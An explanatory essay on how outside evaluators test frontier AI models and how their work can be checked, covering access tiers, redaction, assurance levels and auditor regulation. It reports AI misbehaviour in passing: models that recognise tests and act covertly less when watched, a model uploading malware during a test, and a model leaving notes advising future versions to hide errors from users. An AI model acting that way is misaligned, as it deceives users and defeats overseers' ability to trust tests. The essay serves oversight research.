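Because two evaluators can agree and both be wrong, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic ways of scoring AI agents with the judgements of people who read the same transcripts. These people didn't see the automatic scores or know which model they were judging, so neither could sway them. Human judgements can also be wrong, but they are a sensible reference when no correct answer was planted in advance.

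In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Competitors aren't independent evaluators, since each might benefit from embarrassing the other, but they are unlikely to be too lenient.

### Repeating an evaluation

An evaluator's competence hardly matters if it can't get the same result twice, and AI tools make that harder than it looks. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the behaviour an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background information in its instructions. In one of the paper's conditions, those instructions included the abstract of earlier research on similar misbehaviour. Two evaluators could therefore run the same tool on the same model and disagree because one included more background.

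The tools also change over time. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know how reliable the AI detector was and whether the simulated attacks were up to date. The paper warns that a system may seem to fail less often than it did last year because it has improved or because the detector has changed. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by running the new detector on last year's system.

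People need to check the work of AI assistants even when they aren't comparing results, as METR and Redwood found when they used AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

### Scoring forecasts

When an evaluator forecasts what a model will do, others can later score the forecast. A common method is the Brier score. If the evaluator gives an event a probability p, the forecast's score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The evaluator's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better.

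For example, two evaluators each forecast 20 kinds of incident over the next six months, and two of the 20 happen. One evaluator gives all 20 a probability of 10%, for an average score of 0.09. The other gives 60% to the two that happen and to one that doesn't, and 5% to the rest. Its average score is 0.036, which is much better, because it could tell which incidents were likely.

Evaluators' predictions can be scored only if they include numbers. METR deserves credit for warning about small rogue deployments weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the warning can't be scored because it used the word "plausibly" instead of a probability.

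Forecasts of disasters are also nearly impossible to score. An evaluator that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and one that puts it at 1 in 100,000 will both look right almost every year. For their accuracy to be tested, evaluators would also have to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as whether anyone will find the model getting around a network restriction. If the company fixes a problem in response to a warning, the incident doesn't happen and the forecaster appears to have raised a false alarm. Forecasters can partly avoid this by stating what they expect if the company changes nothing.

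### What evaluators agree on

Evaluators agree to some extent on basic technique. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document around the time of a July meeting in Seoul.

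The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is mostly sound advice about avoiding silly mistakes. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The document describes this as one of the most common and serious errors. It suggests using 2 to 5 questions for initial exploration, 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and the remaining 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap.

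It also recommends that evaluators:

- check a sample of any AI grader's scores against human judgements
- keep full logs, including the grader's, with the exact model version and settings
- compare early results with scores that the developer or others have published, and investigate large differences, since a provider may be running a degraded version of the model.

The last suggestion helps catch faulty setups, but an evaluator could be tempted to keep fixing "errors" until its result matched the developer's. Writing down the plan before the test, which the document calls best practice, would help prevent that.

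The document covers only existing automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties of testing agents. Many safety claims depend on these topics. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next. It would also be well placed to run known-answer tests, because its members could send the same set of faulty and clean systems to evaluators in ten jurisdictions.

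Evaluators don't claim to have mastered AI evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that having many interacting agents instead of a single model adds more sources of variation.

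Conrad Stosz of Transluce still called the results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen said there was now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. That claim is encouraging because Mallen knows the field well, but it would be more convincing with a measured miss rate for the methods behind it.

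## How an evaluator's assumptions can be checked

Even a skilled evaluator with no stake in the result can reach the wrong verdict, for example by testing the wrong model. Suppose a good evaluator gives the company's software agent 3,000 test tasks and finds no leaks. The verdict still rests on several things that the evaluator may not have verified:

1. The model in the tests is the one that the company will use.
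2. The company's records are complete.
3. The tests brought out everything the model can do.
4. The model behaves in tests as it does at work.

If any of these assumptions is false, the 3,000 clean tasks could be very weak evidence. An evaluator can't verify everything, but it can say what it verified and what it assumed, so that readers know where its verdict might be wrong.

### Old versions, missing records and low scores

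Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an outsider may test an early version. METR's forerunner tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group as saying afterward that it would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning (extra training), before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities.

Practice has improved since then. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says outside assessors of its o3 model received the final launch candidates as well as early versions. But a company can still change the instructions, tools or safeguards around a model after testing.

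Missing records are harder to notice because an evaluator can't see what the company left out. METR and Redwood could check for missing records after the Hugging Face attack only because they had a copy of the agents' message board to compare with the transcripts.

A low score on a test of ability may just mean that the evaluator didn't elicit the model's full ability. METR had little time to test o3, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's view that more effort could have produced higher scores. This matters most for a safety case like DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm, because such a case fails if the tests understate what the model can do.

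### Models that recognise a test

The hardest assumption to check is that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, because a model may suspect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Some models say so, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 2025, but others may suspect a test without saying so.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) shows how a model's ability to recognise tests can make a good result harder to interpret. Working with Apollo Research, OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might have improved partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

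The size of this problem depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose that the original o3 recognised none of them, and that the retrained o3 recognises some and never acts covertly when it does. All of its covert actions then come from the tests it doesn't recognise, so:

rate in unrecognised tests = measured rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

| Share of tests recognised | Covert actions in the other tests |
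|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

If the model recognises half the tests, the training still cut covert actions about sixteenfold, but if it recognises 97%, the training may have taught it only to spot tests. Nobody suggests the share was that high, but the true figure is unknown. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for that share, and OpenAI says its results depend on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning.

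The same problem could greatly weaken the evidence for the software agent. If it recognises 2,000 of its 3,000 tasks as tests and behaves especially well in them, only the other 1,000 provide much evidence of how it behaves at work. An agent that leaks data in 1 task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a leak, compared with 5% for 3,000.

Evaluation awareness mostly weakens one kind of evidence, a clean result on a test for bad behaviour, but many safety cases rely heavily on such results. Tests can still provide other evidence. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. Models also sometimes misbehave even when they think they are being tested, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it uploaded malware to the real internet.

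Making tests more realistic helps, but developers and evaluators have to keep improving them as models get better at noticing small signs of artificiality. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by looking for bad behaviour in records of ordinary work, or by examining whether training rewarded it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Outsiders can find such notes themselves only if the developer lets them see the training records.

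### How access turns an assumption into a finding

An evaluator who sees more of the developer's evidence has to assume less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They describe three degrees of access to the model:

- Black-box access means that evaluators can ask the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning.
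- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access includes all the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model.

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Evaluators who can use only the public product may miss a danger because the product's guardrails hide what the model can do, or because the company limits how many questions they can ask. Access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests deals with the guardrails. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps, since it can show whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined to try.

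Grey-box access helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. If people asked the question a million times, the model would give that answer about 100 times. An evaluator who can only ask questions could try 1,000 times and still have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with grey-box access can use the model's word probabilities to calculate the chance of that answer directly.

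False alarms often come from too little time or missing context. An evaluator with four days may mistake a bug in its own test for a dangerous ability and have no time to rerun the test. One who doesn't know how the company's gateway works might count a blocked request as a leak. Charnock and colleagues say that more time and information let evaluators repeat tests and avoid overstating a risk.

More access doesn't guarantee fewer errors, though. In *AuditBench*, some extra tools made the AI investigator worse at finding hidden behaviours.

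Access to private material sometimes changes what an evaluator concludes from a developer's report. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), METR read a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

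The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capabilities, and white-box access when the decision to deploy depends on the result. This is sensible but can be hard to apply, because the developer may not know how big the jump is until someone has tested the model properly.

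### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much an auditor took on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly about one system. An auditor of the software agent might run its own tests but accept the company's word that the model it tested is the final one and that the logs are complete. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

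At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the whole company. They might compare the agent's logs with other records and interview the engineers who ran the tests. They would still have to trust that the company hadn't falsified those records. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

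At AAL-3, auditors would assume even less. They would examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, so they could establish for themselves how the company trained the agent and who could change its gateway. Their main remaining assumption would be that the company wasn't carrying out an elaborate deception.

At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company and would trust only their own methods for detecting it.

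Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and trial audits to make them so. The technical difficulty is that auditors need a way to establish, without taking the company's word, which model ran, what data went into it and whether any logs are missing. According to Charnock and colleagues, the tools that could do this without exposing the company's secrets still need to become more efficient on large computations. The organisational difficulty is that a company would have to open nearly all of its work to outsiders.

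Existing reviews fall far short of AAL-4. METR has acknowledged that the practices in its 2025 review of Anthropic would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report in which unnamed people said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

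Anthropic's position had reportedly shifted by 8 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access Anthropic set out a week later.

Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

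In the second tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact the reports, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions.

The third tier combines similar publication rights with access like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in it so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

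The first tier gives the public the least reason for trust. If SecureBio's report doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether SecureBio found nothing or Anthropic refused to approve the passage. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models operate. Their inexperience is a good reason to let Anthropic correct mistakes, but it could do that by commenting, without a right of approval.

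METR's terms are much better. The ban on seeing model architecture may not matter for most questions about behaviour, but it could if a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, because evaluators often depend on reading a model's reasoning.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI didn't set up tiers. The agreements it announced on 16 November give each evaluator its own task and terms.

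Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News, they will see relevant code and data, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. They can also question intermediate versions of models. This access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. thezvi reproduces Apollo's account of what it can publish.

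The agreements with Apollo and with METR at Anthropic compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
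| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about a redaction | Can question it publicly | Can explain how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

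Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company left 400 bad test runs out of its records. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the missing runs, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is useful, but readers would learn much less from it than from the engineer's statement.

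In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will sample versions of the model from that run, along with its training and test transcripts and the monitoring records. Within those limits, it can choose its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the software that monitors models. Mother Jones criticises the announcement for leaving the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" undefined. Because the first assessment covers only the largest run, readers will have to judge how far its findings apply to other runs.

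Transluce has access to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. It has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This disclosure is especially useful because it will show readers which assumptions Transluce wanted to check but couldn't.

Goodfire will study models' internals during training and help fix problems. It says it will have "deep access", and it will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer without giving the public much reason to believe a safety claim.

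### Does this count as employee-level access?

Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, but these agreements don't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that "nobody has access to internal Slack", OpenAI's staff messaging service.

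Slack messages matter to an evaluator because they may show what a company's staff were worried about, while formal documents record what the company decided. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board, although some of their colleagues did. An outside evaluator who read only the official files could easily have missed it too.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Both points are reasonable, but the agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. With a narrow scope, Apollo may be able to reach a well-supported conclusion about whether training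 rewarded subversion, but it is much less likely to discover a problem that nobody thought to include.

The companies have real reasons for limits. Anthropic says some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. According to The Indian Express, companies also worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues add that this could happen by accident, when an evaluator picks up know-how at one company and uses it at the next. They also note that outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words.

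Precautions to protect a company's secrets can weaken the evaluation. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, which would probably discourage anyone from speaking candidly. They have also discussed barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at the same time. A small organisation like METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would then need separate teams. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, supervised rooms for reading documents, accounts that expire, and logs of which files each person opened. These protect secrets without giving the company control over what the evaluator concludes.

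### What redaction takes away

METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is the clearest example of an evaluator seeing a lot but being able to publish only part of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

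The access raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR could include newer, unreleased models. It also allowed METR to dismiss some weak evidence from informal Slack polls, in which employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The employees had answered with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

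Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the best evidence. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to withhold.

One of the most important questions is whether a major obstacle will stop AI progress over the next 12 months. METR saw no sign of one, although it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't tell whether METR weighed that evidence well. METR itself admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

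The report doesn't show how the third tier will work, because this assessment began earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish explained in a post quoted by ETV Bharat. The power to make "narrowly defined" redactions is much smaller on paper than the right to remove anything that isn't public, and the embedded team's first report should show whether it is also smaller in practice.

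In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to redact reports only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It also asks for a time limit on the redaction process, so that a company can't hold up a report indefinitely. These rules would stop a company from deleting something just because it's embarrassing. They might not have changed much in November, because Anthropic could have argued that telling rivals how to speed up would endanger both its intellectual property and the public.

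A better remedy might be to show the redacted evidence to someone else. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. A second evaluator could read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. Since technical secrets in AI go out of date quickly, companies could also agree to lift some redactions after a year or two.

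### What a report has to contain

Outsiders can check an evaluator's work only if the evaluator reports what it did and what it accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want auditors to state their assumptions and the conditions under which their findings stop being valid.

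For the software agent, a useful report might include:

- Scope: the evaluator tested whether the agent leaks data during maintenance work. It didn't test what happens if an employee deliberately misuses the agent.
- Access: the evaluator used the final version of the model and read the gateway's configuration. The company refused a request for staff messages.
- Methods: the evaluator ran 3,000 tasks, chose them itself, and counted any transfer to an unapproved site as a leak.
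- Assumptions: the evaluator took it on trust that the company's logs were complete and that the agent didn't recognise the tasks as tests.
- Expiry: the findings lapse if the company changes the model or the list of approved sites, or if a leak occurs.
- Unanswered questions: the evaluator couldn't establish whether an approved site forwards data elsewhere.

The conditions under which a finding expires deserve more attention than they usually get. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and software. They recommend automatic monitoring of what changes quickly, such as an agent's configuration, and occasional deeper reviews of what changes slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. A reader of an old report could then check whether it still applied.

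Evaluators already disclose some of what they relied on and what they didn't assess. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR listed the kinds of non-public evidence it had received and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its February 2026 risk report. Apollo has said that its reports on OpenAI will list the questions it couldn't assess.

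AEF-1 is a voluntary standard meant to make good practice routine. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics the evaluator is supposed to examine. According to the AI Evaluator Forum, METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Charnock and colleagues point out that a common standard also saves time, because a developer and an evaluator with only a few weeks don't have to spend them negotiating terms.

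The standard's main weakness is that "enough" access is open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues say AEF-1 doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. A developer could therefore claim to meet the standard while offering less access than the evaluator thinks the job requires. A reader would need the report's account of the access the evaluator had to judge who was right.

### Proving which model took the test

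Technology could replace some of this trust with proof. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the model changes the hash. An evaluator can therefore record the hash of the model it tested and later compare it with the hash of the model in use.

The evaluator still needs to know that the test ran on the model with that hash, and attested computation is meant to show this. The company loads its model into a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't normally see into or alter, and the evaluator loads its tests. The hardware runs the tests on the model and produces a signed record of the model's hash, the test program and the results. Anyone with the chip maker's public key can verify the signature. Neither has to show the other what it loaded, so the company can't train the model to pass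 the tests.

A zero-knowledge proof does something similar with mathematics instead of special hardware. It can convince an outsider that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data it used. Charnock and colleagues mention both methods as ways to give evaluators deeper access without exposing sensitive information, and say that zero-knowledge proofs might also help with access to training data.

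Neither method is ready for routine use on frontier models. Large computations take a lot of resources, and Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave also shifts some of the trust to the chip maker, because a hardware flaw could let someone forge a record.

Even a perfect proof would cover only some of the evaluator's assumptions. It could show that 3,000 tasks ran on a particular model and produced no leaks, but not that the tasks were any good or that the agent hadn't recognised them as tests. A company could also run the tests on ten versions of the agent and reveal only the best result, unless it had to register each test in advance.

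Evaluators can use hashes before the advanced methods mature, because hashes take little computation and work on any computer. An embedded evaluator could publish the hash of the model it tested in its report, then check the company's servers at random times to see whether they are still running the same model.

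## Who checks the evaluators

Most people can't compare hashes or judge whether 3,000 test tasks were any good, so they have to trust an evaluator. But people who can't judge the developer may be no better at judging the evaluator. A government office could vouch for the evaluator, but then people would need a reason to trust the office, and the same problem seems to arise with every additional checker.

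The questions in this regress can get easier at each step, and it can stop at one that people who distrust one another can settle for themselves. Hardly anyone can tell whether a frontier model is safe. Many more people could tell whether an evaluator found 27 of 30 planted faults, and almost anyone could understand an accusation that someone had given the evaluator the answers in advance.

Extra checkers achieve little if people can't judge them either. In the earlier example, a reader who thought there was an even chance that the evaluator only repeated the developer's tests was 90% confident in the system after a pass, compared with 96% for a reader who knew the evaluator was good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licensing office approves 90% of good evaluators and 30% of those that only repeat the developer's tests. The first reader would then be 93% confident after a pass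 from a licensed evaluator. If that reader also thought there was an even chance that the office approves everyone who applies, their confidence would be 91%, only about one percentage point higher than without the licence.

### Five ways to stop the regress

All the usual remedies depend on the public believing something else:

- Accreditation: a body examines evaluators and approves those that meet its requirements. People have to believe that the requirements separate good evaluators from bad ones, and that the body turns some applicants down.
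- Inspection: someone reopens a sample of finished evaluations and looks for mistakes. People have to believe that the inspectors choose the sample and that a bad result has consequences.
- Liability: an evaluator that carelessly passes a dangerous system pays for the damage. People have to believe that a court could tell carelessness from bad luck, and that the evaluator could afford to pay. METR's $71 million in donations wouldn't begin to cover a catastrophe.
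- Competing evaluators: several organisations examine the same claim and can contradict each other in public. People have to believe that they don't share the same blind spots or depend on the same client.
- Published methods: evaluators release their tests and data so that anyone can look for errors. People have to believe that someone competent is looking.

Competition probably requires the least expertise from the public, because people can see that experts disagree even when they can't tell who is right. But evaluators can contradict each other only if they examine the same thing, and in OpenAI's November pilot each of the four evaluators has a separate task. Published methods also help much less when the developer redacts the evidence. Accreditation and inspection are the most promising remedies for secret evidence, because an inspector can read the confidential file too. Financial auditors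 have the same problem with their clients' private records, which is why people who want to regulate AI evaluators often use accounting as a model.

### How America inspects its accountants

Until 2002, America's big accounting firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report in early January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. That summer, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, to review the firms instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget.

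An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit an American public company. Every year, inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years. They choose some of the firm's audits, often the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the staff. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing public companies or revoke the firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread cheating on internal training tests and for misleading the investigators.

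The board's staff reported that 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the rate was 39% overall and about 20% for the four biggest firms. These figures probably make auditing look worse than it is, because inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, and a company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was poor. They are still far more useful than the clean reports that the firms used to give each other, because investors can use them to compare firms and see whether they are improving.

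The board keeps inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls from the public if the firm fixes the weaknesses within 12 months.

The board has also had trouble with its own staff. KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits inspectors were about to examine, which gave the firm a chance to improve the files first. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and over separate cheating on training exams. The board also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but that provision was removed in the Senate.

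### An equivalent for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' quality, which wouldn't have to wait for legislation.

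The paper's proposed accreditation programme would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. Separate endorsements make sense because a team might deserve approval for biology but not cybersecurity. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they would be subject to the accrediting body, though not every contributor endorses every proposal.

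An inspector could reopen the evaluator's file on the company's software agent and ask why the evaluator had classified three ambiguous logs as glitches, or what evidence it had that the company's records were complete. Such inspections could start now, but AI has few detailed standards to compare an evaluation with. Accounting inspectors can compare an audit with standards their profession has built up over decades. An inspector of AI evaluations could often show that an evaluator hadn't followed its own plan, but would find it much harder to show that the plan was inadequate.

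### How laboratories earn accreditation

Accreditation works well for laboratories partly because it is narrow. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to watch the staff carry out tests. They check that the laboratory's methods work, that it knows its margin of error, and that it does well in proficiency tests. The body accredits the laboratory only for particular tests, so approval to measure lead in water doesn't cover pesticides. Accreditation bodies assess one another under an international agreement, which makes the checking circular rather than endless. This is tolerable because a second laboratory can repeat a doubtful measurement. An AI evaluator might reasonably earn accreditation for running a fixed set of hacking tasks, but accrediting its judgement of a whole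 safety case would be much harder.

### What the law asks

By early December 2026, several places had passed or proposed rules for AI evaluators:

| | Who must use an outside evaluator | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Criteria for evaluators due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | From 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | From 1 January 2028 |
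| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, with exceptions | Published in July 2025 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | Not yet law |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September. CNBC reports that Anthropic had backed them in August and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates an official category of evaluator, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Applicants must describe their qualifications, methods and metrics. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies, and can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

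To judge competence, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and has enough technical experts. To judge independence, it must consider whether the applicant depends on the developer for its operations or management, and whether the developer controls its conclusions. The developer may pay an IVO market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. These conditions would have allowed the ordinary pollution audits in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors.

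The law also doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit against the agency's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a specialist commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for advanced safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The enacted law gives the work to a general government agency, which has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

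AB 1405 sets up a public registry, and from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. An embedded evaluation that a company arranges for other reasons apparently wouldn't count.

The registry's independence rules are more detailed than those in SB 813:

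- An auditor can't have a financial or business relationship with the developer that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although it can accept reasonable pay for the audit.
- It can't audit work that it designed or carried out itself.
- Its staff can't look for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would have made them wait a year afterwards.
- It can't assign someone who had an important role in the audited work as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months.

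A team's members must also have enough knowledge and skill between them for the audit, but the team can register without passing a test. It only has to send the agency a description of itself, its certifications and its procedures, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the state's attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead, and their existing board investigates them.

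Auditors must describe the limits of each audit, including important gaps in their access, and keep the supporting documents for 10 years, which would help a later inspector or investigator. But the law requires them to give the report to the developer, not to publish it.

Illinois goes further by requiring developers to be audited. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires the companies it covers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The audits are annual, and Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require them. Because developers commission their own audits, they have some opportunity to look for a lenient auditor.

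Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. MINT Research notes that signatories must also give them adequate access, information and time.

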